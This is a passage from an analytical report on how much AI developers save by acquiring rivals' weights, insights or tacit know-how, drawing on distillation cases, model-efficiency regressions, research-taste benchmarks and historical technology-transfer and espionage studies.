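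American companies distill Chinese models too. Thinking Machines, a US developer, pre-trained its Inkling model itself but began fine-tuning it with data from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, according to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, a White House official, argued in April that distilled abilities might not last as companies get better at detecting and limiting distillation. A company that depends on a rival's outputs also has to find another model to learn from if the rival keeps its best model private.

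### What weights provide, and what they leave out

A developer that has a model's weights can run the model on its own chips without the owner's continued cooperation. It can also fine-tune the model for a new purpose, or train another model using all of the original's reasoning and output probabilities. If it only wants a working product, it can avoid nearly all the development cost.

Many developers start from a model that someone else has published. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) analyses 1,981 American and Chinese open-weight models from a public leaderboard. Of these, 189 were official releases and 1,792 were fine-tuned or otherwise derived by the wider community. The coding company Cursor used Moonshot's Kimi to help build its Composer 2 agent, according to Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory*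 (2026). These examples show that published weights are easy to build on, but they don't show how much each developer saved.

Weights are much less informative about how to make the next model. Banerjee, in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, writes that they reveal the architecture "but not much else". The size and arrangement of the weights show how many layers a model has and how they connect, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that this can reveal some algorithmic innovations. But weights are only the end state of training, so they don't record the training data, how the learning rate changed, which rewards the developer used in reinforcement learning, or which designs it tried and abandoned.

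Even the architecture may take work to reconstruct if the weights come without code. One contributor to the forum discussion *How useful could stolen AI model weights be* recalls that getting Google's Gemma model working properly took considerable effort, even though Google had published a paper and an implementation, which contained errors. This is an anecdote, but it suggests that getting a new architecture working from the weights alone could take much longer.

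Banerjee describes two ways in which a model's weights could still help with research. If the owner had trained the model on internal documents, the recipient might be able to learn some of the owner's methods by asking the model questions. And an unreleased model that is good at AI research could speed up the recipient's own work. In his hypothetical example, the model makes the owner's research five times as fast, and the recipient gets the same speedup. The real benefit would probably be smaller for a recipient with few chips, because running the model would leave fewer of them for experiments.

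Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate the longer-lasting value of an insight with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which made language models much more useful to ordinary users. A company that learned of the method before its publication could have improved every language model it trained from then on, although it would not have had a finished model.

Weights also lose value as methods improve. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of language model performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, and with no change in chip prices, a developer could match a $100 million model a year later for about $35 million.

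To compare the savings over time, suppose a company plans three generations of models, with final training runs that cost $100 million, $200 million and $400 million. It can obtain either the weights of a model as good as its planned first generation or an insight with a compute multiplier of 2.

| Generation | Cost without help | Saved by the weights | Saved by the insight |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $100 million | $100 million | $50 million |
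| Second | $200 million | none | $100 million |
| Third | $400 million | none | $200 million |
| Total | $700 million | $100 million | $350 million |

The weights save more at first, but the insight saves more in total by the second generation. The example leaves out exploration spending and slightly understates the savings from the weights, which the company could also use to help train the second model. It also assumes that the insight works equally well at every scale and stays secret. If somebody published the same method before the second generation, the insight would have saved the company only $50 million, half as much as the weights.

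## How much AI research knowledge cannot be written down?

Anyone who obtains a paper, a program or a weight file can copy it in seconds, but learning to use it takes longer. A recipient without the skill has to hire people who have it or learn by trial and error, and either option adds to the absorption cost. Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, argued in the 1950s and 1960s that much human knowledge is tacit or, as he put it, "we can know more than we can tell". Most people can recognise a face or ride a bicycle, for example, but can't explain how they do it.

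If a leading AI developer's advantage is mostly tacit knowledge, a rival could steal all of the developer's documents and still struggle to use them. But a single leak could give away much of the advantage if it consists mostly of facts that fit on a page.

### A laser that nobody could build from a paper

In *The TEA Set*, the sociologist Harry Collins (1974) studied how laboratories learned to build a new device, the TEA laser. It uses carbon dioxide at about atmospheric pressure, which gives a more powerful beam than the thinner gas in earlier lasers. But at this pressure, electricity tends to jump through the gas as a spark instead of spreading evenly. A Canadian defence laboratory got the first TEA laser working in 1968 and announced it in early 1970. In summer 1971, Collins found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to, and interviewed people at each. He later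 interviewed people at the five North American laboratories that had helped pass the technique on to Britain.

Nobody he spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, even with unpublished drafts and internal reports, although several had tried. Laboratories succeeded after visiting or telephoning a laboratory that already had a working laser, or after someone moved between the two. Even then, they often failed at first and had to ask for more help. But anyone who had already built the simpler of the two main versions could build another in a few days.

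In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), Collins gives an example of what the written sources left out about building a laser. A circuit diagram shows that a wire joins the capacitor to the upper electrode, but not how long the wire should be. People who worked from the diagram put the heavy capacitor on the bench, which made the wire too long for the laser to work. People who had seen a working laser built a frame that held the capacitor close to the electrode.

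A written instruction to keep the wire short would have solved this problem, but the people with working lasers didn't fully understand them either. One laboratory gave others equations for the shape of the electrodes, along with the impression that the shape had to be very precise. One recipient found these electrodes impossible to make. Another British laboratory made them roughly with templates and a file, an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins thinks that cooperation between the laboratories could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000, as much as the equipment for a whole laser might cost.

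The study covers only a few laboratories, and people who could telephone an expert had little reason to keep struggling with the papers. Collins accepts that a laboratory could have reinvented the laser without help. One British and one French laboratory were no more than six months behind the Canadians with the more advanced version. So working without personal contact may have delayed a competent laboratory by months, but probably wouldn't have stopped it.

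### Secret, unwritten and unwritable knowledge

Some of the laser builders also withheld information on purpose. A scientist at the Canadian laboratory told Collins that an article always contains enough to show that you have done something, but never enough for anyone else to do it. Others answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing. This secrecy has little to do with whether the knowledge could be written down, because a rival with the right notebook could have read the answers.

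A recipient may lack knowledge because the leader keeps it secret, because nobody has bothered to record it, or because the people who have it can't put it into words. A thief can copy a secret document. To get knowledge that nobody has recorded, the recipient has to interview, visit or hire someone who has it. To learn a skill that people can't describe, the recipient has to practise alongside someone who has it or develop it from scratch.

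Collins (2000), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire*, divides the knowledge that scientists pass on through personal contact into five kinds.

| Kind | What the learner lacks | Could someone write it down? |
|---|---|---|
| Concealed | Tricks that the expert left out on purpose or for lack of space | Yes, immediately |
| Mismatched salience | Details that the expert doesn't think to mention and the learner doesn't think to ask about | Yes, once somebody notices the gap |
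| Ostensive | Things that only a demonstration can convey | No, but showing them is enough |
| Unrecognised | Habits that matter although nobody realises it | Only after the science improves |
| Uncognizable | Abilities like speaking one's native language grammatically | Perhaps never |

He applied this scheme to a measurement that Western physicists had been unable to repeat for about 20 years. A team in Moscow had measured how slowly vibrations die away in sapphire crystals, a property called the quality factor. The team reported values of up to 400 million, while nobody elsewhere got above about 50 million. In 1998, physicists from Glasgow spent a week in Moscow, and a Moscow scientist then worked in Glasgow for a week. Neither visit produced a high value. The group measured more than 100 million in June 1999, during the Moscow scientist's second week in Glasgow.

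The Glasgow physicists had learned to hang the crystal from a much shorter thread and to make their exploratory measurements in a rougher vacuum, which halved the two and a half hours of pumping before each one. In the 90 hours they worked during that last visit, the shorter pumping time raised the maximum number of measurements they could make from 36 to 72. The group's leader said the most important lesson was patience. His team would have accepted a result after a morning of repeated runs, whereas the visitor kept making tiny changes for days.

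Each of these lessons can be stated in a sentence. Collins thinks that no uncognizable knowledge (the kind people cannot put into words) passed between the two groups, because they already shared a scientific language, and he suggests that slightly fuller reports would help others repeat experiments. Much of the knowledge in this case could therefore have been written down. Still, the physicists discovered what the reports left out only by working side by side, and the transfer took about a year even with a willing teacher.

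### Which parts of AI development are tacit?

This kind of problem is less common in AI research than in laser building, because nearly all AI research happens on computers. A training script specifies every setting, including those whose importance nobody has noticed, so a recipient of the complete code gets the software equivalent of the short wire without having to know that it matters. The judgement behind the code is harder to copy. The table gives examples from four kinds of work.

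| Work | Easier to write down | Harder to pass on |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing experiments | Past results, including failures | Which of many possible experiments to run next |
| Spotting a failing run | Records of past problems, limits that trigger an alarm | Whether an unfamiliar pattern will correct itself |
| Operating a large cluster | Software, settings, repair procedures | How specialists work together when several things break at once |
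| Curating data | Filters, the share of text from each source | Which kinds of text are worth trying |

Knowledge of data curation is probably protected more by secrecy than by being hard to write down. Developers that publish their weights still keep their data mixes secret, according to Buck and Anders in *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI*, a post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. But a data mix is essentially a list of sources with a percentage for each, so an employee could memorise one and write it down for a new employer.

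Operating a cluster depends more on skill, although software can replace some of it. Nvidia's Megatron-LM library, for example, saved Meta's OPT-175B team some work, but the team still had to deal with repeated hardware failures itself. Collins describes equipment replacing skill in a similar way in laboratories, where "turnkey" devices eventually let people run an experiment without the original expertise.

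Know-how also becomes less tacit with time. Collins points out that new experiments go through a stage when nobody fully understands them. A developer training a larger model than anyone has before is at that stage, because its run may fail in unfamiliar ways. A recipient that copies the model a year later can use better software and read about the failures. Tacit knowledge should therefore hinder a company more if it wants to match the leader's next model than if it only wants to match the last one.

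### Are the valuable secrets short?

Dario Amodei has given two answers to this question that seem to conflict. At a Council on Foreign Relations event in March 2025, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he said that many algorithmic secrets are "$100 million secrets that are a few lines of code". When John Collison, host of the podcast Cheeky Pint, reminded him of the remark on the show in August, Amodei replied that as the field matures, it becomes more about "know-how and ability to build complex objects". He said that simple ideas tend to become known or get discovered independently before long, while methods that are difficult or tedious to implement tend to be "more collective" and so are harder to leak.

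Both remarks could be right, because a secret can be very valuable even if rivals would soon discover it themselves. Suppose a company spends $1 billion a year on compute, and a few lines of code let it do the same work for 10% less, saving $100 million a year. A rival with the same compute budget that steals the code saves only $25 million if it would have discovered the same thing three months later.

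Now suppose the same 10% saving comes from a complicated system that the rival would have needed two years to build alone. With the leader's design documents, the rival can build it in nine months and get the benefit 15 months sooner, which is worth $125 million before subtracting the engineers' pay. So know-how that is hard to steal can also be worth more to a thief who manages to use it.

Amodei had reasons to emphasise different points on the two occasions. He made the first remark while asking the US government to help protect AI companies from espionage, and the second while explaining how his company could keep a commercial lead. Even in August, he said that Anthropic restricts secret information to the employees who need it, which would be pointless if the company's advantage could not be put into words.

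Collins came to see an important form of tacit knowledge as collective, located in society and not in any individual, according to Taber's review of one of his later books. He had whole societies in mind, but the idea partly fits a large company, where much of the ability to train a frontier model depends on specialists who know each other's work.

### The "secret sauce" study

Researchers have also tried to measure developers' private advantages by comparing their models. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, collected 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They compared each model's training compute with its score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU test of general knowledge. Their regression, which finds the values that best fit all the models at once, has this form:

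ln(score ÷ (1 − score)) = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + period effect + developer effect + remainder

The score is the fraction of questions answered correctly, adjusted for guessing, so the left side is the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. Ten times as much compute raises the log-odds by 0.79. The period effect captures methods that spread through the whole field, and the developer effect captures any consistent advantage a company has over small developers. The remainder is specific to each model.

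An effect of size d gives the same improvement as multiplying compute by

10^(d ÷ 0.79)

The period effect for the last part of the sample was 0.69, which corresponds to a compute multiplier of about 7.5. The table gives multipliers for some of the developers, calculated with the same formula.

| Developer | Effect | Standard error | Compute multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 0.28 | 0.22 | 2.3 |
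| Meta | 0.54 | 0.28 | 4.8 |
| Anthropic | 0.74 | 0.66 | 9 |
| OpenAI | 0.81 | 0.69 | 10 |
| Microsoft | 1.41 | 0.09 | 61 |
| Nvidia | 1.41 | 0.07 | 61 |

The estimates for the leading companies are very uncertain. A rough 95% interval for OpenAI runs from 0.2 to about 550, so the data don't show whether it was more efficient than small developers. The effects for Anthropic and xAI aren't statistically significant either.

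Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of the differences in performance at the frontier to compute. They compared the best model at the start of the period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, with the best at the end, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Performance, measured in log-odds, rose by about 2.5. Compute contributed +2.9, shared progress +0.7 and OpenAI's advantage over Meta +0.3. The remainder, which is specific to each model, was 1.3 lower for GPT-4.5 than for Llama 2 70B.

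That last number would mean that GPT-4.5 was surprisingly inefficient, but it may mostly reflect an overestimate of the model's compute. Mertens and colleagues used an outside estimate that implies about 4 × 10²⁷ operations. The hardware that Epoch AI thinks OpenAI used would have performed only about 1 to 5 × 10²⁶ operations at 35% of its peak speed. With the same regression formula, this lower estimate would reduce the contribution of compute from 2.9 to between 1.7 and 2.2, which is still most of the 2.5-point rise. The general conclusion also held when Mertens and colleagues left out all the models whose compute estimates came from the same outside source.

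The developer effect is a poor measure of tacit knowledge because it includes anything that consistently helps one company's models. Mertens and colleagues list high-quality datasets, teacher models and fine-tuning strategies alongside engineering skill. A recipient could copy a dataset or buy a teacher model's outputs without learning any tacit skills.

Some of the apparent efficiency of Nvidia's Minitron 4B comes from starting with another model. Minitron reached 18% on the adjusted score with about 2.5 × 10²¹ operations, enough to train 4 billion weights on only about 100 billion tokens, a third as many as GPT-3 was trained on. But Nvidia made Minitron by cutting down a larger model it had already trained, and the operation count leaves out the compute used to train that larger model.

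Efficiency varies widely even among one company's models. After adjusting for developer and period, a model at the 90th percentile was 41 times as efficient as one at the 10th. A company's tacit knowledge can hardly explain such large differences between its own models, since the same staff may have worked on several of them. Some of the variation may come from companies training models specifically for certain tests. On a set of hard mathematics problems, the gap was 186-fold, and Mertens and colleagues suggest that some developers may have targeted mathematics.

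But the study could also understate the importance of know-how. A company needs a lot of skill to keep tens of thousands of chips working on one model, and the benefit of that skill shows up in the regression as an effect of compute. If a newcomer bought as many chips as OpenAI but could use only half of them effectively, it would appear in the data as a developer with less compute. The study also leaves out reasoning models, whose training involves newer methods that fewer people understood at the time.

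### Can a company hire the knowledge it lacks?

If tacit knowledge belongs to individuals, a company should be able to buy it by hiring them. Meta tried this in 2025, when it recruited researchers from its rivals for a new laboratory and reportedly offered some of them $100 million or more. It also paid about $14 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a data company whose chief executive, Alexandr Wang, came to lead the laboratory. Neither figure is the price of know-how alone, because the pay also covered years of future work and the $14 billion also bought a stake in a business.

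Meta's Muse models give some indication of what it gained by hiring from other companies. Muse Spark 1.2 had the best result in Salunkhe and colleagues' test of reproducing papers without code. But the test included no Claude, GPT or Gemini models, so it doesn't show whether Meta had caught up with the companies it hired from. Meta also had enormous computing power and years of experience with Llama, and might have made much of this progress without the new staff.

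Amodei said on Cheeky Pint that many Anthropic employees turned Meta down, and that Anthropic kept its staff better than any other AI company. If the people who refused knew things that those who accepted didn't, Meta would have gained only some of the skills, however much it paid.

Anthropic's history is probably better evidence that know-how moves with people. Amodei, who had helped develop GPT-2 and GPT-3 at OpenAI, left with a group of colleagues at the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic. He said at CFR that the company had a first version of Claude just before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, but delayed its release by roughly six months. The group needed less than two years to set up a company and build a model that could have competed with ChatGPT. Because the seven co-founders left together, they kept more of their collective knowledge than seven strangers from different companies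 would have had. But they also had the GPT-3 paper and other published research, and nobody knows how long a less experienced team with the same money would have taken.

A stronger test would track when companies adopt particular techniques. If a company began using a difficult method soon after hiring one of the method's inventors, and similar companies that made no such hire took a year longer, that year would be a reasonable estimate of the time the hire saved. Outsiders seldom know which methods companies use, so they can't easily make this comparison.

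### What insiders know

Buck and Anders estimate the value of inside information by asking how many months into the future Buck would have to see to learn as much as he would by working at a frontier company. Buck, the post's main author, is an AI safety researcher who regularly talks to company staff. His median guess is 2.5 months, which is similar to the median answer from the employees he asked.

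The estimate concerns information that is useful for making AI safe, so it may be wrong for someone trying to build a more capable model. Amodei told CFR that the cost of a given level of intelligence falls by about four times a year. At that rate, 2.5 months of progress is roughly equivalent to a compute multiplier of 1.3, which would cut the cost of a training run by about a quarter. A recipient that already knows less than Buck could gain more.

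Buck and Anders consider algorithms and architectures the least important part of what insiders know. They point out that openly available models aren't far behind secret ones, although they add that distillation may hide how much the open developers' methods lag. There have been exceptions. Anthropic and OpenAI knew about the improved balance between model size and data before DeepMind published its formula, and OpenAI kept the work behind o1 secret for about 10 months. Both insights were simple enough to explain in writing. Secrecy gave the companies a head start, but rivals adopted both methods once they learned of them.

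The crystal ball measures information but not skill. Someone who learned everything a company's engineers could tell them might still be unable to keep a large training run going. So the estimate of 2.5 months covers secret and unwritten facts but is very little help in estimating the value of tacit skill.

### Turning know-how into text

Developers have written down a good deal of this know-how. Meta published the OPT-175B team's logbook, a daily record of problems and attempted fixes. In 2023, Google researchers released a guide to tuning neural networks that explains how to plan a series of experiments, and in 2025 Hugging Face released guides to training models on many chips. The Olmo 3 team's logs show what a normal run looks like as well as how one fails.

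Even very detailed instructions may leave readers with questions. Collins mentions an unusually thorough article on the TEA laser, with scale drawings, photographs and manufacturers' part numbers. An American laboratory that decided to follow it first telephoned the authors to check that the tolerances were right. Someone who trains a model from another team's logbook probably has similar questions, particularly if the hardware is different. But a telephone call takes far less time than months of experiments, and the laboratory knew what to ask because it had read the article.

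AI agents may make research knowledge easier to record. A human researcher who tries an idea for an hour and abandons it often leaves no record, whereas a company can keep everything an agent writes while it works. These records would include many of the failures that papers leave out. They would also make more of a company's know-how possible to steal.

### Can models learn research judgement?

Choosing the right experiment may well depend on knowledge that people can't write down. Researchers call this knowledge "taste" and usually acquire it through years of practice. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested AI models for taste on eight open-ended AI research tasks, such as selecting data for pre-training or making a model resist hostile prompts. To separate judgement from programming skill, the model being tested proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a second model,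 always Claude Opus 4.8, wrote and ran the code.

Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computation on one H100 chip. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, many with recent experience at organisations such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The experts first spent 4 to 16 hours reading about their field, then worked with the same programming model under the same limits, without AI help in designing experiments. The comparison used only the best human attempt at each task.

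If a model takes 20 hours to reach a score that the best expert reaches in 40, its compute multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), compared with 0.07 for OpenAI's earlier o1. Opus 5.5 therefore typically needed about 17 hours of computation to match an expert's 40 hours. Its attempts cost an average of $282 each, and the experts' cost $9,123.

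This is strong evidence that the ability to choose experiments isn't confined to people with years of experience at a leading company. It doesn't show that anyone has written the ability down, because Opus 5.5 acquired it through training and nobody can read it out of the model's weights as a list of rules. But a recipient that can pay to use the model doesn't need such a list. Tacit skill passes slowly from person to person, while a company can run as many copies of a skilled model as it has chips for.

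The experts were still better at one important part of the work, judging whether a result was more than random variation. In the strongest human attempts, the expert first measured how much the score varied when nothing changed, then ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result. The experts may have learned this habit from long experience, but Jaffe and Sherburn describe it in one sentence, and a developer could easily include it in a model's instructions.

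Each task also had a fast and reliable score, which frontier developers often lack. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the multiplier for Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few tasks, the drop could be due to chance, and the experts had been able to see the scoring method. All the experiments ran on a single chip, so they did not test judgement about which small-scale results will hold in a very large model.

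Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 of the final submissions by originality. Neither the models' submissions nor the experts' contained a component that was new to the research literature. Of the experts' entries, 72% combined known methods and 20% only tuned an existing recipe.

*TasteVal* gave every contestant a problem to work on, so it doesn't show how well models choose problems. Other tests suggest they are weaker at this. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers would prefer. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for another human researcher and 50% for random guessing. The test has only 92 pairs, so Fable 5's true rate could be from about 50% to 70%.

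*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave models the research literature up to 2025 and compared their proposals with what human researchers published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions but did much worse at predicting the specific approaches. A proposal that differs from what people did could still be good, so this measures similarity to human researchers more than quality. *rTaste* (2026) assessed quality more directly by asking models to propose small experiments inspired by recent papers. Most of the proposals were sound, but few opened a new direction.

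A recipient of design knowledge may not need much help choosing problems, because it can already see from the leader's results which ones were worth solving. It mainly needs to choose experiments that adapt a known method to its own model and hardware, which is close to the task on which Opus 5.5 outperformed the experts.

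## What did industrial technology transfers save?

No AI developer has published figures showing how much a rival's knowledge saved it. Economists have better figures for older industries. They have asked companies what copying costs and followed factories for decades after foreign experts left.

### The cost of imitating a product

Edwin Mansfield, Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner published the first measurements in 1981. As Mansfield recounts in *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*, they collected data on 48 new products from American chemical, drug, electronics and machinery companies. Competitors had already imitated 34 of the products. For the other 14, each product's original developer estimated what an imitation would take.

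On average, imitation cost 65% as much as the original and took 70% as long. But the averages are a poor guide to any single product, because about half of the products cost either less than 40% or more than 90% as much to imitate as to develop. For one product in seven, imitation was no cheaper than innovation, often because the innovator had know-how, gained from long experience with related products, that was not in its patents.

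Mansfield and his colleagues counted everything needed to bring a product to market, including factories and the start of marketing, so the saving on research and development alone may have been larger than the 35% average. If factories and early marketing made up half of the original cost, and the imitator paid just as much for them, the imitator's research and development would have cost 30% of the innovator's, a saving of 70%.

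Patents accounted for little of the cost of imitation. The companies estimated that a patent typically raised that cost by 11%, and by about 30% for drugs. For two of the unpatented products, they thought a patent would have made imitation cheaper, because it would have forced the innovator to disclose something it had kept secret.

Levin, Klevorick and colleagues (1987), in *Appropriating the Returns from Industrial Research and Development*, put similar questions to 650 research managers in 130 American lines of business, from milk to guided missiles. They asked what a competitor would typically have to spend to duplicate an innovation, as a share of the innovator's research and development cost. The table gives the answers for new products, with cost and time shown as medians across industries.

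| New product | Cost of duplication | Time needed | Industries where duplication cost half or less | Industries where it cost more than the original, or would come too late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, unpatented | 26–50% | 6–12 months | 53% | 4% |
| Ordinary, patented | 51–75% | 1–3 years | 16% | 9% |
| Major, unpatented | 51–75% | 1–3 years | 14% | 9% |
| Major, patented | 76–100% | 1–3 years | 4% | 33% |

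A better way to train a model is more like a new manufacturing process than a new product. The managers thought that duplicating an unpatented process, ordinary or major, would typically cost 51–75% of what the innovator spent on research and development. If that range held for OpenAI's $5 billion of research compute in 2024, a rival could duplicate the results for about $2.6 billion to $3.8 billion, a saving of 25–49%. In the earlier example, a recipient that avoided half of OpenAI's exploration and spent $0.45 billion on absorption saved 36%, which falls within that range.

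This range is only a rough guide. The answers are opinions about typical cases, and managers in the same industry disagreed so much about costs that the differences between industries were not statistically significant. Both studies also cover individual innovations that worked, so they probably leave out most of what the innovator spent on other projects that failed. OpenAI's exploration spending includes its failures, which a well-informed rival could skip, so the saving in AI could be larger.

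### The cost of transfer between willing partners

A company that sets up a factory abroad wants it to succeed and can send documents, machines and staff, whereas an imitator usually works without the innovator's help. Teece (1977), in *Technology transfer by multinational firms*, measured the value of all the resources needed to move a manufacturing technology successfully from a plant in one country to a plant in another. This "resource cost of transfer" is close to what this report calls absorption cost, except that it also includes what the leader spends on teaching.

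A recipient can spend more to finish sooner. In *Time-Cost Tradeoffs*, also from 1977, Teece used data on 20 projects that built factories abroad with American technology, and estimated how much the cost of each would rise if the company hurried. He expressed this as an elasticity, so a value of 1.5 means that finishing 10% sooner costs about 15% more. Elasticities were higher for technology that nobody had commercialised before. Similarly, an AI developer that rushes to adopt a rival's newest method may well pay more for each month it gains than it would with a method that several companies already use, so it could save a lot of time but very little money.

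### Steel plants with and without teachers

Most transfers combine equipment and teaching, which makes it hard to tell how much each contributes. A political quarrel between China and the Soviet Union in 1960 separated the two parts. In the 1950s, the Soviet Union had agreed to help China build the "156 Projects", groups of heavy-industry factories that copied Soviet ones. *Technology Transfer and Early Industrial Development* (Giorcelli and Li, 2026) follows the 304 steel plants in this programme for over four decades. Each plant was due to receive modern Soviet machinery with blueprints. Soviet experts would then spend about three years there, training its engineers, supervisors and technicians.

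Almost everything arrived late. Fires, floods and railway accidents destroyed equipment meant for China, and Soviet experts had to wait while their interpreters learned Chinese. Meanwhile, the new plants ran on old Chinese machines. In July 1960, as relations between the two governments broke down, the Soviet Union suddenly withdrew its experts and stopped deliveries. By then, 98 plants had received machines and training, 91 had received only machines, and 115 had received neither.

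Three Chinese plants, at Baotou, Tangshan and Taiyuan, were meant to copy the same furnace plant in Volgograd. The Soviet Union shipped furnaces to Baotou and Tangshan in 1957, but a fire destroyed the one for Taiyuan. Soviet experts reached Baotou in 1958 but had to go home before they could visit Tangshan. Gardner Clark, who studied the Soviet and Chinese steel industries, visited all three plants in the early 1960s. He found systematic quality control and good steel at Baotou. At Tangshan, which had the same kind of furnace, workers were copying Soviet designs "without thinking" and scrapping an enormous amount of steel. Taiyuan was still using its old equipment.

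Giorcelli and Li compared how each plant's output changed after the year in which it received, or should have received, its machines. They estimated the effect of machines and the additional effect of training. The comparison is fair only if the plants that received these transfers weren't already better. The three groups had similar workforces, output and productivity beforehand, and similar output trends over the previous five years. Soviet machinery was also hard to redirect to more promising plants, since each set copied a particular Soviet factory and the experts had learned to operate only that set.

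For two years, plants with only new machines produced no more steel than plants with neither machines nor training, probably because their workers struggled to operate the equipment. They then pulled ahead, by 12.0% in the seventh year, but the lead shrank and was no longer statistically significant after 20 years. Plants with both machines and training were already 7.9% ahead of the machines-only plants after two years, 19.1% ahead after 20 and 48.7% ahead after 40. All three groups used similar numbers of workers and similar amounts of iron and coke, so the plants with training got more steel from similar inputs.

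Some of what the experts taught was simple. They introduced a way of sampling molten metal that cut analysis time from 50 minutes to two, so workers could correct a batch before it was finished. They also taught engineers to service machines before they broke down. The trained plants' lead kept growing by roughly 1% a year for 40 years, whereas one-off improvements like these should produce a lead that stays about the same size.

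The growth seems to come from changes the trained plants later made themselves. By the late 1960s, newer designs had made the Soviet machines obsolete. China was almost closed to foreign technology, yet the trained plants developed a new steelmaking process and replaced Soviet equipment with continuous casting furnaces. The experts had encouraged them to set up their own research laboratories, and they went on to hire more engineers and open technical schools. Plants that had received only machines were no more likely to make these changes than plants that had received nothing. After 1978, when all the plants could buy Western equipment, the trained ones bought less to replace their own machines and more to add to them.

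This is strong evidence that equipment alone doesn't give a recipient a lasting advantage, but weaker evidence about tacit knowledge. The training included mathematics, physics and chemistry that anyone could find in a textbook. The experts also brought technical data and designs, and took their materials home. A machines-only plant therefore lacked some documents as well as teachers. No group received training without machines, so the results don't show what training alone would have achieved. Giorcelli and Li also didn't measure development costs. A plant that makes 20% more steel from the same inputs has gained something like a compute multiplier of 1.2, which is different from saving 20% of the cost of developing the technology.

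### What East Germany gained from spying

The Chinese plants had willing teachers, at least until 1960. East Germany had to take much of its foreign technology without its owners' consent, because Western countries restricted exports to the communist bloc. Its foreign intelligence service ran informants in Western companies, many of them mid-ranking engineers. *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2020) estimates how much this spying helped East German industry between 1970 and 1989.

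Glitz and Meyersson's 2017 working paper, which has the same title, describes the data. The service's database survived the fall of the Berlin Wall and lists 189,725 pieces of information, each with a date, keywords and the source's code name. Glitz and Meyersson used the keywords to assign each piece to one or more industries. They then tested whether East German productivity caught up faster in industries that had received more information relative to their output, after adjusting for both countries' own research and for how far behind the East had started. Productivity here means the output an industry gets from a given amount of labour and equipment.

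East Germany's gap with West Germany shrank by an extra 6.9 percentage points when an industry received 1.4 more items of stolen information per million euros of output, according to *The benefits of industrial espionage*, a summary from the Barcelona School of Economics. To check that spying caused the change, Glitz and Meyersson looked at industries whose informants had suddenly stopped reporting, and found somewhat larger effects. They also found that the stolen information had no effect on the gap between West Germany and other developed countries, as one would expect if East Germany kept it to itself.

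In the published version, Glitz and Meyersson estimate that the ratio of East to West German productivity would have been 13.3% lower at the end of the Cold War without the spying. This is a relative change, so if the East had been half as productive as the West, for example, it would have been about 43% as productive without espionage. The working paper's estimate was much smaller. It put the productivity gap at 189% in 1989 and calculated that the gap would have been 6.3 percentage points larger without the spying, which implies a ratio only a few per cent lower. All the versions show a benefit from spying, but its estimated size depends a lot on the method.

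A relatively small number of high-quality items accounted for most of the gain. This fits the suggestion that some AI secrets are only a few lines long but worth $100 million, and it means counting stolen files is a poor way to estimate how much a thief has saved.

The gains were also particularly large in industries that were already close to the West German level, even though industries further behind had more to learn. Electronics is a partial exception. It started and remained far behind, but the spies targeted it more than any other industry, and according to the working paper's estimates, its gap would have been 562% without espionage instead of 416%. A large amount of information can apparently help even a weak recipient.

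### Why capable recipients save more

The most likely explanation for the larger gains near the frontier is absorptive capacity. An engineer who already makes a similar product can tell which part of a stolen drawing is new and has the tools to try it. Glitz and Meyersson's result doesn't prove this explanation, because the more advanced industries may have received information that suited them better, but several other findings also suggest it.

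The research managers surveyed by Levin and colleagues thought only three to five companies in a typical industry could duplicate a major innovation. They also rated ways of learning about a rival's technology on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Way of learning | New products | New processes |
|---|---|---|
| Doing independent research | 5.0 | 4.8 |
| Taking the product apart | 4.8 | 4.1 |
| Licensing the technology | 4.6 | 4.6 |
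| Hiring the rival's researchers | 4.1 | 4.0 |
| Publications and technical meetings | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Reading patents | 4.0 | 3.9 |
| Talking to the rival's employees | 3.6 | 3.6 |

A company may learn most about a rival by doing its own research. One manager explained that finding out what a competitor has done often helps a company's own projects too. Similarly, Mansfield says countries that spend heavily on research in an industry tend to start making its new products early, even when somebody else invented them. In his view, much of the purpose of research is to respond quickly to rivals and improve on their results, a purpose missed by economists who treat research only as a way to produce inventions.

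Hiring has a low average score, but its score varies widely between industries. In a group of 43 industries, hiring a rival's researchers scored highest as a way to learn about new processes, at 5.1, and conversations with the rival's staff came second. AI probably belongs in that group, since its researchers often move between companies and many of its methods can't be seen in the product.

The cost model shows how much absorptive capacity can be worth. Suppose a leader spent $100 million on exploration. A recipient with an active research team might avoid 70% of that cost and spend $10 million on absorption, for a net saving of $60 million. A recipient without such a team might avoid only 30% and spend $25 million, for a net saving of $5 million. The team would save the recipient an extra $55 million on this one transfer, even if it never discovered anything itself.

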